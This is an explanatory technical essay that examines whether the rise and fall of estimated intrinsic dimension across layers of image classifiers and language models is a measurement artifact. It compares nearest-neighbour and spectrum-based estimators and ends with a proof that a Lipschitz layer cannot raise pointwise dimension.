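# Is the rise and fall of intrinsic dimension across network layers a measurement artifact?

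## What the rise-and-fall profile is and how dimension is measured

A deep neural network processes its input in stages called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Researchers often study the geometry of these lists to learn what happens between input and output. Intrinsic dimension (ID) has drawn particular attention since 2019. It is roughly the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the data locally at a given layer. In many image classifiers and language models, the estimated ID rises over the early or middle layers and falls towards the output. Plotted against depth, it forms a hump, which some researchers call the hunchback. A plainer name is the rise-and-fall profile.

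Some researchers read this curve as a sign that networks first unpack their input and then compress it, and others use it to locate the layers in which a language model analyses the meaning of a text. Both uses assume that the curve describes the network. But dimension is hard to estimate from a few hundred or a few thousand points in a space with thousands of axes. Because the result depends on the estimator, the sample and the scale of measurement, some or all of the rise and fall could be an artifact of the method.

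### Representations, point clouds and intrinsic dimension

Suppose a layer has 4,096 units. For one photograph it produces 4,096 activations. That list is the layer's representation of the photograph, and it defines a point in a space with 4,096 axes. Five hundred photographs give 500 points, called a point cloud. A network with 32 layers turns the same photographs into 32 clouds, and researchers compute the dimension of each cloud and plot it against depth. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce one representation per token at every layer, so researchers also have to decide which token's representation to use for the whole text.

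A set of points can have a lower intrinsic dimension than the space that contains it. Each point on a loosely rolled sheet of paper has three coordinates in the room, but two numbers, its positions along and across the sheet, are enough to locate it. The sheet's intrinsic dimension is therefore 2, although no flat plane contains the rolled sheet. In *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) scattered 2,500 points over such a roll and estimated its dimension as 2.01 with their TwoNN estimator. They also applied it to 598 pictures of a face, each with 4,096 pixels, in which only the pose and the lighting changed. The accepted dimension of that collection is 3, and their estimate was 3.5.

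These numbers are estimates of the pointwise dimension. If m(r) is the share of the data distribution inside a ball of radius r around a point, the pointwise dimension is the limit of log m(r) / log r as r shrinks to zero. On the sheet of paper, a ball with a tenth of the radius contains a hundredth of the mass, so the dimension is 2. In a solid block it would contain a thousandth, so the dimension would be 3. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) uses this limit as its reference and shows that the common nearest-neighbour estimators are all meant to estimate it.

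The definition of dimension takes a limit at ever smaller scales, and the result can differ from the dimension at larger scales. Facco and colleagues considered a flat plane whose points also jitter very slightly in about twenty other directions. Strictly, this cloud has a dimension of at least twenty, because the points spread in all of those directions within a small enough ball. At any scale well above the jitter, its dimension is 2. They preferred the second answer. Their motivating case was a simulated molecule of N atoms, which strictly moves in 3N dimensions, although the forces between its atoms allow appreciable movement in only a few directions. They thought a useful estimate should count those "soft" directions. From the beginning, TwoNN could therefore be taken to estimate either the strict limit or a practical number that holds at a chosen scale. Much of the later dispute about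 neural networks is over which of the two the published curves are supposed to show.

### The two landmark observations

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, made the first systematic measurement across whole networks. They took 14 image classifiers (AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They drew 500 images from each of the seven largest ImageNet categories (five dog breeds, koalas and butterflies) and treated each category as a separate point cloud. For each category and layer they examined, they picked 450 of the 500 points at random, computed the TwoNN estimate, repeated this five times and averaged the results. The published curves are averages over the seven categories.

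To compare networks of different lengths, Ansuini and colleagues plotted the estimates against relative depth, which runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. The VGG and ResNet curves nearly coincided as they rose. They peaked at about 100 to 120 at a relative depth between 0.2 and 0.4, then fell to values on the order of ten at the output. These dimensions are far smaller than the layer widths, which reach about 800,000 units in VGG-16. The estimates for AlexNet rose less steeply, and those for a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, did not rise at all.

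The heights of the profile are less certain than its shape. Ansuini and colleagues report that TwoNN is close to the truth up to a dimension of roughly 20 and underestimates beyond that, so they advise treating larger values as lower bounds. This applies to nearly the whole hump. The low values near the output are in the range where TwoNN is dependable, and the study's best-known numerical result comes from there. For the last hidden layer, using about 2,000 images from all categories mixed together, the estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. Networks with lower estimates made fewer classification errors, with a correlation of 0.94 between dimension and error.

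Five years later, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) reported a hump in language models in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They examined OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. All five have 32 layers with a constant width of 4,096, so changes in width cannot explain the hump, as they might in image classifiers, whose layers change size with depth. The texts came from Bookcorpus (novels), WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) and the Pile (a mixture of web text, code, books and papers). From each corpus, the team drew five separate batches of 10,000 sequences. Each sequence was 20 tokens long and could end mid-sentence. They represented each sequence by its last token, the only one whose representation can draw on the whole sequence in these models. Each cloud therefore had 10,000 points, compared with 450 in the image study. They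 estimated dimension with GRIDE, a relative of TwoNN that can use more distant neighbours.

The estimated dimension was on the order of ten, roughly two orders of magnitude below the width. In four of the models, the main peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. Cheng and colleagues set these boundaries by convention, ending the peak at the first inflection point after the maximum and starting it at the nearest earlier layer with an estimate at least as high. The peak was lower on Bookcorpus than on the other two corpora but began at nearly the same layer. Lengthening the sequences to 128 tokens for Pythia and OPT on the Pile hardly changed the results.

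"Rise and fall" simplifies these curves somewhat. All five models also had a second peak near the output. It was usually smaller than the first, but in OLMo the two were equally high. Cheng and colleagues did not analyse the second peak.

They did analyse the function of the layers under the main peak, by training small classifiers, known as probes, to predict particular properties of the text from the representations. Around the peak, probes for grammatical and semantic well-formedness came close to their best accuracy, while a probe for sentence length was losing accuracy. Across the combinations of model and corpus, next-token prediction tended to be better when the peak started earlier (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the onset and the model's average surprisal on the text). These results are why their title refers to an "abstraction phase". The probe results would still hold if the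 estimates peaked in those layers for some reason other than intrinsic dimension.

Both studies found a rise and fall, but comparing the heights of their profiles would mean little because one used TwoNN on 450 images of a single category and the other used GRIDE on 10,000 snippets of mixed text. The studies are also not fully independent, since the physicist Alessandro Laio co-authored both, as well as the papers that introduced the two estimators.

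### From neighbour distances to a dimension

For each point, TwoNN uses only the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to its second nearest. Facco and colleagues start their derivation from one assumption, that the density of points is constant from each point out to its second neighbour.

A ball of radius r in d dimensions has a volume proportional to r^d. The ball that just reaches the first neighbour therefore has a volume v₁ proportional to r₁^d, and the shell between the first and the second neighbour has a volume v₂ proportional to r₂^d − r₁^d. Under constant density these two volumes are independent random quantities with the same exponential distribution, whose rate is the density. Now divide one by the other. The density cancels, and the quotient R = v₂/v₁ exceeds any given value s with probability 1/(1 + s). Write μ for the distance ratio r₂/r₁. Since R = μ^d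 − 1, it follows that

P(μ > m) = m^(−d), for m ≥ 1.

This is a Pareto law whose only unknown is d. There is also a shorter derivation. Given the position of the second neighbour, the first is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂, so the chance that it lies within r₂/m of the centre is the ratio of the two volumes, m^(−d). In high dimensions, the first and second neighbours are therefore almost equally far away. The second is more than twice as far away as the first for one point in four on a plane, but for only one in 1,024 in ten dimensions.

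Taking logarithms gives the estimator. If μ follows the Pareto law, then ln μ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d, and so

ID = 1 / (average of ln μ over all points).

If the second neighbour is typically about 10.5% farther away than the first, the average log ratio is 0.10 and the ID is 10. If it is typically about 5% farther away, the average is 0.05 and the ID is 20.

The original TwoNN procedure estimates the same d by fitting a line. Facco and colleagues sort the ratios and plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, where F is the fraction of points with a ratio up to μ. They then fit a straight line through the origin, and its slope is d. They leave out the largest 10% of the ratios because a few isolated points can tilt the line badly. On a 20-dimensional test cloud with many extreme outliers, the slope was 6.05 with all points and 22.16 after trimming. On a well-behaved 14-dimensional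 cube, trimming only changed the slope from 14.09 to 13.91.

Because the ID is the inverse of a small average, high estimates depend on tiny differences in distance. An average log ratio of 0.010 gives an ID of 100, and 0.0083 gives an ID of 120. At the top of the image-classifier curves, the second neighbour is therefore less than 1% farther away than the first on average, and a shift of a fifth of a percentage point changes the estimate by 20 dimensions. If the ratios are independent, the relative standard error is close to one over the square root of the number of points, or about 5% for 450 points. Bias is a greater danger than this random error, because in high dimensions even the second neighbour is far away, and the density may vary over that distance.

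Two other estimators extend the same reasoning to more neighbours. The older of them, which Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004, usually goes by the abbreviation MLE, for maximum-likelihood estimator. It uses all the distances r₁ to rₖ from a point to its k nearest neighbours:

ID at the point = 1 / (average of ln(rₖ/rᵢ) for i = 1 to k − 1).

With k = 2, the average has a single term, ln(r₂/r₁), and the formula reduces to the TwoNN ratio. Levina and Bickel combined the local estimates into one number for the whole cloud by taking their plain average. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani pointed out that maximum likelihood requires averaging the inverses and inverting the result, and many later studies do so. The choice affects the result. For two points with local estimates of 5 and 20, the plain average is 12.5 and the corrected one is 8.

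The other extension is GRIDE, from Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*. It keeps the economy of TwoNN, one ratio per point, but takes the ratio between two more distant neighbours, usually the k-th and the 2k-th. For μ = r₂ₖ/rₖ the same shell argument gives the density

f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / [B(k,k) μ^((2k−1)d+1)],

where B is the beta function, a standard normalizing constant. Setting k = 1 brings back the Pareto law of TwoNN. For larger k no formula gives d directly, so a computer searches for the value that makes the observed ratios most probable, and Denti and colleagues prove that there is only one such maximum. The logic is easy to check by hand when k is large. The ball around 2k neighbours holds twice as many points as the ball around k, so it has about twice the volume, and the ratio of the radii is close to 2^(1/d).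 That makes 1.41 on a plane, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.035 in twenty.

Using more distant neighbours makes the estimate less sensitive to noise. Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points along a spiral curve, which has dimension 1, and added noise to all three coordinates. TwoNN gave 2.99, close to the noise's dimension of 3. GRIDE gave 2.70 with the 100th and 200th neighbours, 1.56 with the 250th and 500th, and 1.00 with the 750th and 1,500th. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2022) describes a similar spiral in two dimensions, where the estimate is 2 while neighbours are closer together than the width of the noise and settles at 1 once they are more than ten times that far apart. However, using more distant neighbours requires the density to be constant over a larger region.

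The letter k means different things in different papers. In the MLE, it is the rank of the farthest neighbour used, so k = 20 uses no neighbour beyond the 20th. Cheng and colleagues use k for the nearer of the two GRIDE neighbours, so their typical k = 32 compares the 32nd neighbour with the 64th. Schulte and Rügamer use the rank of the farther neighbour to give the upper limit of their range. Their language-model curves average six GRIDE estimates, the first comparing the 1st neighbour with the 2nd and the last comparing the 32nd with the 64th.

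### Measures that use variance instead of neighbours

A second family of measures describes how the cloud's variance is spread over straight directions, without using neighbours. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular axes through the cloud and the variance along each one. These variances are the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the covariance matrix. Any dimension computed from these eigenvalues is a linear dimension. It does not account for curvature, so the rolled-up sheet of paper occupies three straight directions even though its intrinsic dimension is two.

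The participation ratio (PR), which Doimo describes among earlier approaches, is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

For four equal eigenvalues (1, 1, 1, 1), the PR is 4²/4 = 4. For (100, 1, 1, 1), it is 103²/10,003, or about 1.06, because one direction carries nearly all the variance. Both clouds need four coordinates, and with enough points a nearest-neighbour estimator would give a dimension of four for both. A single direction with very large variance can therefore flatten a PR curve while the structure in the remaining directions does not change.

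Ansuini and colleagues also used a simpler count called PC-ID, which is the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance. It gives 4 for the first example and 1 for the second. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, they found a PC-ID of about 200 and a TwoNN estimate of about 18, and they took the gap as evidence that the cloud is strongly curved. Researchers disagree about whether linear and nonlinear measures even rise and fall together.

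Spectral entropy, also known as von Neumann or matrix-based entropy, treats the eigenvalues as a probability distribution. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂, …, and the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is high when many directions share the variance and low when a few hold most of it. Four equal eigenvalues give ln 4, or 1.39, and (100, 1, 1, 1) gives 0.16. Raising e to the entropy gives a count comparable with the other measures, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. Schulte and Rügamer subtract the mean of the cloud before computing the entropy, so that it reflects the spread of the points and not their common distance from the origin.

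### Two meanings of "artifact"

The claim that the rise-and-fall profile is an artifact can mean two things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

A procedure artifact is a shape that the measuring procedure would produce regardless of what the network had learned. The rise and fall would be an artifact if, for example, the estimator produced a hump for any stack of 32 layers, or if the hump appeared only with 450 points and vanished with 50,000. We can test for this by varying either the measurement or the network while holding the other fixed. Ansuini and colleagues varied the network by running the same analysis on an untrained VGG-16. They got a nearly flat curve, which is one of their reasons for calling the hump "a genuine result of training".

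A misread quantity is a real change in the representations that researchers wrongly describe as a change in intrinsic dimension. In this case, the hump is reproducible and training creates it, but it is not a change in dimension. Schulte and Rügamer take this position. They measured the curves again in image classifiers and language models and, like earlier researchers, found that the estimates rise in the early layers. They say they do not question the earlier empirical results. They argue mathematically that, under broad conditions, the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next, so a rising estimate must reflect something else. They suggest it reflects how variance is spread over linear directions. Comparing trained and untrained networks cannot answer this objection, because both sides expect training to change the curve.

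An experiment by Ansuini and colleagues shows how the two meanings can differ. Their small digit network had shown no initial rise in estimated dimension. They then added a random brightness shift to each MNIST image, the same for every pixel in the image and very large compared with the brightness of the digits themselves. The estimated dimension of the input fell from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on the altered images still classified about 98% of them correctly, but the estimate now rose and then fell across its layers. Ansuini and colleagues concluded that the early layers remove variation irrelevant to the task, such as brightness, and that the estimate rises as they do so.

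That account is plausible, and it makes an artifact of the procedure alone unlikely, because the estimator stayed the same and the hump appeared after a definite change in the data. But a brightness shift doesn't remove the other differences between handwritten digits, so the pointwise dimension of the images cannot have dropped from 13 to 3. The estimate dropped because brightness now dominated the distances between the 1,800 images in each sample. If the goal is to count the soft directions at that scale, 3 is a reasonable answer and the later rise is real, but it would be a mistake to read that rise as an increase in pointwise dimension.

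## Whether linear and nonlinear measures of dimension agree

Linear measures of dimension use only the variances of the representations along straight directions. They should rise and fall with the hump if it reflects a change in how variance is spread across those directions. If only nearest-neighbour estimators produce the hump, the representations must have structure that the variances don't capture. Published findings are mixed. Ansuini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that linear estimates do not reproduce their results, while Schulte and Rügamer found in 2026 that one linear measure, spectral entropy, closely follows the estimated intrinsic dimension.

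### PC-ID before and after training

Ansuini and colleagues first looked for a gap in the eigenvalues. A flat 18-dimensional cloud of points with a little noise would have 18 large eigenvalues and then a sharp drop. They found only a smooth decline in every network, so they chose the 90% threshold ad hoc. The resulting PC-ID was one to two orders of magnitude larger than the TwoNN estimate. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, for example, PC-ID was about 200 and the TwoNN estimate was about 18.

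The evidence that linear and nonlinear measures differ in the shape of their curves, and not only in height, comes from VGG-16. The untrained network had no hump in its TwoNN curve, but its PC-ID curve looked much the same before and after training, so the PC-ID curves alone could not distinguish the trained network from the random one. This is the main support for the claim that linear estimates miss the effect. The finding is narrower than the claim because it covers only one linear measure in one architecture.

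PC-ID is also imprecise here. A set of 500 images has at most 499 nonzero eigenvalues, so the count cannot exceed 499, regardless of the network. Ansuini and colleagues also computed PC-ID from the correlation matrix, which rescales every unit to the same variance, but applied TwoNN to the original distances. This rescaling raises the participation ratio of two uncorrelated units with variances of 100 and 1 from 1.02 to 2.

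Rescaling also makes the result depend on the axes that describe the layer. Rotating the axes leaves all distances and covariance eigenvalues unchanged, but it can change the correlation matrix. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, tested a related linear count called parallel analysis, which shuffles each coordinate separately in a copy of the data and keeps the leading components whose eigenvalues exceed those of the copy. Karasan rotated the hidden axes of five language models without changing what the models compute. In a version of the test that only centred the data, the count changed in 1,141 of 1,200 cases, although the covariance spectrum stayed the same. The problem is probably minor for VGG-16, because Ansuini and colleagues got qualitatively similar results from the raw covariance.

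### What the Gaussian surrogate test shows

TwoNN underestimates high dimensions, so its bias could in principle explain the gap between 200 and 18. To check this, Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to a synthetic Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the last hidden layer of VGG-16. If that covariance were enough to produce a low estimate, the synthetic cloud would have had one too. They report that its estimate was instead two orders of magnitude larger than the real cloud's. It also grew as they added points, while the estimate for the real cloud stayed low and stable.

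This growth is expected, because a Gaussian cloud extends in every direction that has any variance. Its pointwise dimension is therefore the number of nonzero eigenvalues, however small most of them are. As the sample grows and the neighbours get closer, the estimate rises slowly towards that number.

The two clouds have the same covariance, so every linear dimension computed from it is the same for both, apart from sampling error. The test therefore shows that the covariance alone does not explain the low TwoNN estimate in this layer. Some non-Gaussian structure in the real cloud lowers the estimate.

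Ansuini and colleagues attributed the structure to curvature, but other structures would pass the same test. For example, ten flat five-dimensional sheets, each pointing in its own directions, can together span 50 dimensions. Almost every point has its nearest neighbours on its own sheet, so TwoNN gives about 5, while a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance has a dimension of 50, even though none of the sheets is curved.

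Language models group their representations in clusters. For *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) took 10,000 Wikipedia passages that each ended in a noun and varied the number of different final nouns from 1 to 10,000. In the early and middle layers of the language model Qwen3-8B, passages that ended in the same noun formed tight clusters. GRIDE's estimate was low when both of its neighbours lay inside one cluster, and it then described how a single noun varies with its context. The estimate began to rise when the rank of the farther neighbour reached the number of passages per noun, as expected, since neighbours beyond that rank must belong to other nouns. Clustering alone can explain this result, and a Gaussian surrogate would have no clusters.

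*Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) provides separate evidence that image representations are curved. It examined the 2019 conjecture by estimating curvature directly, layer by layer, in convolutional networks. Curvature changed with relative depth in a similar way across several architectures, and networks with a larger curvature gap between their last two layters tended to be more accurate. Curvature therefore probably explains part of the gap between 200 and 18 in VGG-16, but it is not known how much of the gap comes from curvature and how much from clusters.

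The greater limitation is that the reported test covers one layer at the end of the network, while the hump peaks in the first half. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, supplies the mathematics that makes this matter. Hadfield asks what TwoNN would find in a Gaussian cloud with a given spectrum. The squared distance between two random points of such a cloud is

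2 (λ₁Z₁² + λ₂Z₂² + …),

where the λs are the variances along the principal axes and the Zs are independent standard normal variables. Only the variances enter. For a Gaussian cloud with a fixed number of points, the expected TwoNN estimate therefore depends on the spectrum and on nothing else.

Hadfield then approximates this weighted sum by matching its moments to those of a chi-squared variable, which is a sum of ν squared normals with equal weights, and derives a spectrum-based dimension from the match. The simplest version is easy to work out. The weighted sum in brackets has mean Σλᵢ and variance 2Σλᵢ². A chi-squared variable with ν terms, multiplied by c, has mean cν and variance 2c²ν. Setting the means and the variances equal gives

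ν = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

which is the participation ratio. Typical distances in a Gaussian cloud thus vary about as much as they would in a cloud spread evenly over PR directions. Nearest neighbours lie in the extreme tail of the distances, where the approximation is rougher, but there is a clear reason to expect TwoNN and PR to move together when a cloud is roughly Gaussian.

If the clouds in the early and middle layers are close to Gaussian at the scale of neighbour distances, the rise in TwoNN reflects a change in the spectrum, and linear measures could replace TwoNN. If those clouds are as far from Gaussian as the one in the last hidden layer of VGG-16, the spectrum doesn't explain the rise. Running the surrogate test at every layer would distinguish the two cases, because a surrogate curve with the same hump would suggest that the spectrum explains it.

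### The match between entropy and estimated dimension

Schulte and Rügamer looked for a linear measure that reproduces the curve. They compared the spectral entropy of the centred clouds with the estimated ID in ten networks. For the language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Pythia-6.9B), they used the last token of 10,000 WikiText prompts. They tested three vision transformers on 5,000 ImageNet images, and four convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34) with Ansuini and colleagues' seven-category design. In the language models, entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell in later ones, as the ID estimates did. They report a similarly strong connection between entropy and estimated ID in the vision networks.

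Schulte and Rügamer judged the match between the ID and entropy curves by eye and gave no correlation coefficients. Their plots for the vision networks put the two measures on separately scaled vertical axes, so the plots can show whether the curves turn at the same depth but not whether they change by comparable amounts. Even so, the plotting cannot easily explain agreement across ten networks of three kinds. Schulte and Rügamer attribute the small deviations to entropy using the whole point cloud while the ID estimators use only near neighbours. They take the match as evidence that the ID curves reflect the spread of variance.

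Both studies tested VGG-16 on the same kind of images, but they summarized its spectra differently. Ansuini and colleagues used PC-ID and concluded that linear estimates miss the effect, while Schulte and Rügamer used entropy and concluded that a linear measure captures it. Neither study computed both summaries. Schulte and Rügamer also used only pretrained networks, so their results do not show whether the entropy curve of a random VGG-16 is flat, as its TwoNN curve is, or resembles the trained network's curve, as its PC-ID curve does. Comparing the entropy curves of random and trained VGG-16 networks would be the fairest test of the 2019 claim.

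### One spectrum, several dimensions

The two findings can both be right, because PC-ID and entropy compress a spectrum into one number in different ways. Take three spectra whose eigenvalues each add up to 100:

| Spectrum | Eigenvalues | PR | Exponentiated entropy | PC-ID | Nonzero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one of 50, fifty of 1 | 3.9 | 14.1 | 41 | 51 |
| B | ten of 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
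| C | twenty of 5 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 20 |

For spectrum A, the participation ratio is 100² / (50² + 50 × 1²), or about 3.9. PC-ID is 41 because the first component explains 50% of the variance and each of the next forty adds 1%, for a total of 90%. The entropy is 0.5 ln 2 + 0.5 ln 100, or 2.65, and its exponential is 14.1.

Suppose one layer has spectrum A and the next has spectrum B. PR rises from 3.9 to 10, while PC-ID falls from 41 to 9 and the exponentiated entropy falls from 14.1 to 10. If the second layer has spectrum C instead, PR and the exponentiated entropy both rise, while PC-ID falls from 41 to 18. In a network whose layers changed from A to C, the entropy would rise with TwoNN but PC-ID would not.

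The measures disagree because they give different weights to the largest eigenvalue and the long tail of small ones. PR squares the eigenvalues, so the single large one in spectrum A contributes 2,500 of the 2,550 in the denominator. In the entropy, the fifty small eigenvalues contribute 2.30 of the 2.65. PC-ID depends on how far into the tail the count must go to reach the threshold. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026), a study of how varied language models' outputs are, makes the same point about PR and effective rank, a count based on entropy. The two often agree in direction but can differ in size when the tail is heavy, because entropy is more sensitive to it. Extreme activations can produce a valley in an entropy or PR curve because both measures are also sensitive to the top of the spectrum.

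The example shows that the findings are compatible, but it does not show that VGG-16 has spectra of this kind. The term "linear dimension" is too loose to settle the dispute, because all three formulas are linear, yet whether spectrum A or C has the higher dimension depends on which formula is used.

### Both kinds of measure on the same networks

Nearest-neighbour estimators agree well with one another. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) applied TwoNN, the MLE and a modified GRIDE to AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, using samples of 500 images. All three estimates rose and then fell across the layers, and the modified GRIDE peaked at 22% to 24% of the depth in AlexNet and VGG-16. This agreement is limited support for a real rise and fall, because all three estimators rely on ratios of neighbour distances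 and can share biases.

*Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues, 2019) provides a more independent check. It combines a local estimate from nearest-neighbour distances with a global one based on a graph. The global method links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, measures the shortest paths through the graph, and looks for the dimension of a sphere whose distances have the most similar distribution. Because the paths follow the bends of the point cloud, this method covers long distances without treating the cloud as flat.

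Recanatesi and colleagues applied both nonlinear estimates to a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and to a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), treating each class as a separate cloud. Both estimates rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, with values on the order of ten, so the hump in these networks does not appear only among the closest neighbours. They say that linear methods greatly overestimated the dimension of the image datasets, but they do not show the data. They also did not publish a participation-ratio curve, so their study does not show whether linear measures rise and fall across the layers too.

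Before training, the local estimate in the ResNet rose almost steadily with depth, whereas Ansuini and colleagues had found a nearly flat curve in an untrained VGG-16. Training raised the ResNet's local estimate slightly in the early layers and clearly lowered it in the last ones. The ResNet's global estimate already rose and fell with depth before training, and training raised it in every layer.

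Recanatesi and colleagues give an essentially linear explanation for the fall. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, adds noise because it updates the weights from small random batches of data. They modelled this noise as random disturbance of the output weights in a two-layer network and showed that it acts like a penalty on the total squared activity of the hidden layer. The penalty shrinks activity in directions that the output weights do not use. In the linear case, the hidden representations end up only in the directions that the output weights do use, at most ten for a ten-class task. When they injected extra noise into a seven-layer network during training, the estimated dimension fell more steeply across its layers, as expected from the model. This kind of contraction should lower both linear and nonlinear estimates of dimension.

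Linear and nonlinear measures disagree in the last layers of a speech-recognition network. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) computed effective rank, PR and TwoNN on the same data. On clean speech, from the peak at layer 15 to the final layer, 17, effective rank fell from 186 to 137 and PR from 57 to 37, while TwoNN rose from 9.0 to 12.3. Distorted recordings gave similar results. For speech recorded from a distance, for example, PR fell from 32 to 15 while TwoNN rose from 10.1 to 12.4. The paper interprets this as the variance gathering in fewer directions while the local dimension survives. The comparison covers only the end of one network, and the rise in TwoNN is small, but the result is a counterexample to any general rule that entropy-based measures and ID estimates fall together.

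The position of the peak can also differ. *Neural Network Complexity of Chaos and Turbulence* (2022) summarizes earlier measurements of ResNet-56 classifiers, in which an "effective dimension", meant to capture how many independent features a layer represents, increased with depth and dropped only just before the final classification layer. In the ResNets that Ansuini and colleagues measured, the TwoNN estimate peaked between 20% and 40% of the depth. These results are far apart, though they are not a controlled comparison because the image collections were different. Hadfield reports that a spectrum-based dimension decreases as token embeddings pass through the layers of BERT-base and a small distilled DeepSeek model, and does not mention an initial rise.

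### What each measure responds to in language models

The most detailed comparison in language models focuses on the text and model size more than on depth. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, generated 17-word sentences from a fixed grammatical pattern, filling each open position from a list of 50 words. They chose every word independently in one version and tied neighbouring words in groups of two, three or four in the others, which cut the number of independent choices from 12 to 6, 4 or 3 without changing how often each word occurred. For each version, they drew five sets of 10,000 sentences and made a second copy with the words shuffled. They tested seven sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, plus Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each layer, they computed TwoNN and the number of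 principal components needed for 99% of the variance, using the last token.

TwoNN gave values on the order of ten, while the component count was on the order of a thousand. Both increased with the number of independent choices in the sentences, but they responded very differently to model width. Across the Pythia models, each additional unit of width went with about 0.46 more components for the sentences with the most independent choices, and 0.81 more for natural text from the Pile. The corresponding slope for TwoNN was about 0.002 in both cases. The component count therefore partly reflects model width, which makes it a poor basis for comparing models of different widths.

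Shuffling the words made the TwoNN estimate collapse to a low range and the component count rise. The component count was also higher for text that a standard file-compression program compressed less, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 1.0 in Llama, Mistral and the Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters. For TwoNN, the same correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.05. Lee and colleagues concluded that linear dimension reflects the superficial variety of the word sequences, while nonlinear dimension reflects their meaning.

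The opposite responses are solid evidence that the two measures are not interchangeable, but the interpretation in terms of meaning is less certain. The original sentences all end in one of 50 job titles, whereas the shuffled ones can end in any of several hundred words. Osman and colleagues found that, when neighbours stay within same-word clusters, a greater variety of final words lowers the ID estimate even though the sentences remain meaningful. That could happen here too, because TwoNN uses only the two nearest neighbours, and a typical final word would still end more than a dozen of 10,000 shuffled sentences. If the last token came from the final word rather than a full stop, this change in vocabulary could explain some of the collapse. Shuffling the sentences while keeping their final words in place would test this.

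Lee and colleagues also computed PR but declined to interpret it because it was lower than the TwoNN estimate, which they took to violate the rule that a cloud's intrinsic dimension cannot exceed its linear dimension. (Two of their figure captions say PR was higher, but their reasoning makes sense only if it was lower.) In that rule, linear dimension means the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the cloud, and PR can be far smaller. For example, a Gaussian cloud with spectrum A has 51 dimensions and a PR of 3.9. Lee and colleagues also note that as many components as the PR indicated explained only 60% to 80% of the variance. A PR below the TwoNN estimate is therefore no reason to discard either estimate.

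Neither kind of measure can serve as the standard for the other. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested both on spheres of known dimension, from 1 to 8, placed in a 32-dimensional space with 500 points and a little noise. TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of about 2 to 18, and gave 18.7 for a dimension of 1. On a circle of radius 1, 500 points lie about 0.013 apart along the curve, while noise of 0.05 in each of 32 coordinates moves a point by about 0.28, so the distances between nearest neighbours are mostly noise. The PR of these points would be about 2.3, which is closer to 1 but still too high, because even a perfect circle spreads its variance over two directions.

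## Why the true dimension cannot rise with depth, and what the estimates respond to

No estimator can serve as the standard for the others, but a theorem can rule out some answers. Schulte and Rügamer prove that a layer cannot raise the pointwise dimension of the point cloud it receives, so the rising half of the hump cannot be a rise in pointwise dimension. How the theorem applies to the published curves is less clear, because it describes a limit as distances shrink to zero, while every estimate comes from a finite sample whose points lie some distance apart.

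### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

A map f is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

for every pair of points x and y. The map may push points apart, but never by more than a factor of L. Doubling every coordinate is Lipschitz with L = 2. The square root is not Lipschitz near zero. It sends 0 and 0.0001 to 0 and 0.01, which are a hundred times farther apart, and the factor grows without limit as the second number approaches zero.

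For the proof, take a point x, its image y and a small ball of radius ρ around x. The map sends the whole ball into a ball of radius Lρ around y, so the second ball contains at least as much of the data as the first. Write m₀ for the share of the data inside a ball before the layer and m₁ for the share after it. Then

m₁(Lρ) ≥ m₀(ρ).

Now take logarithms and divide by log(Lρ), which is negative for small ρ and therefore reverses the inequality:

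log m₁(Lρ) / log(Lρ) ≤ log m₀(ρ) / (log ρ + log L).

As ρ shrinks, log ρ goes to minus infinity while log L stays fixed, so log L drops out. The left side becomes the pointwise dimension after the layer, and the right side becomes the pointwise dimension before it.

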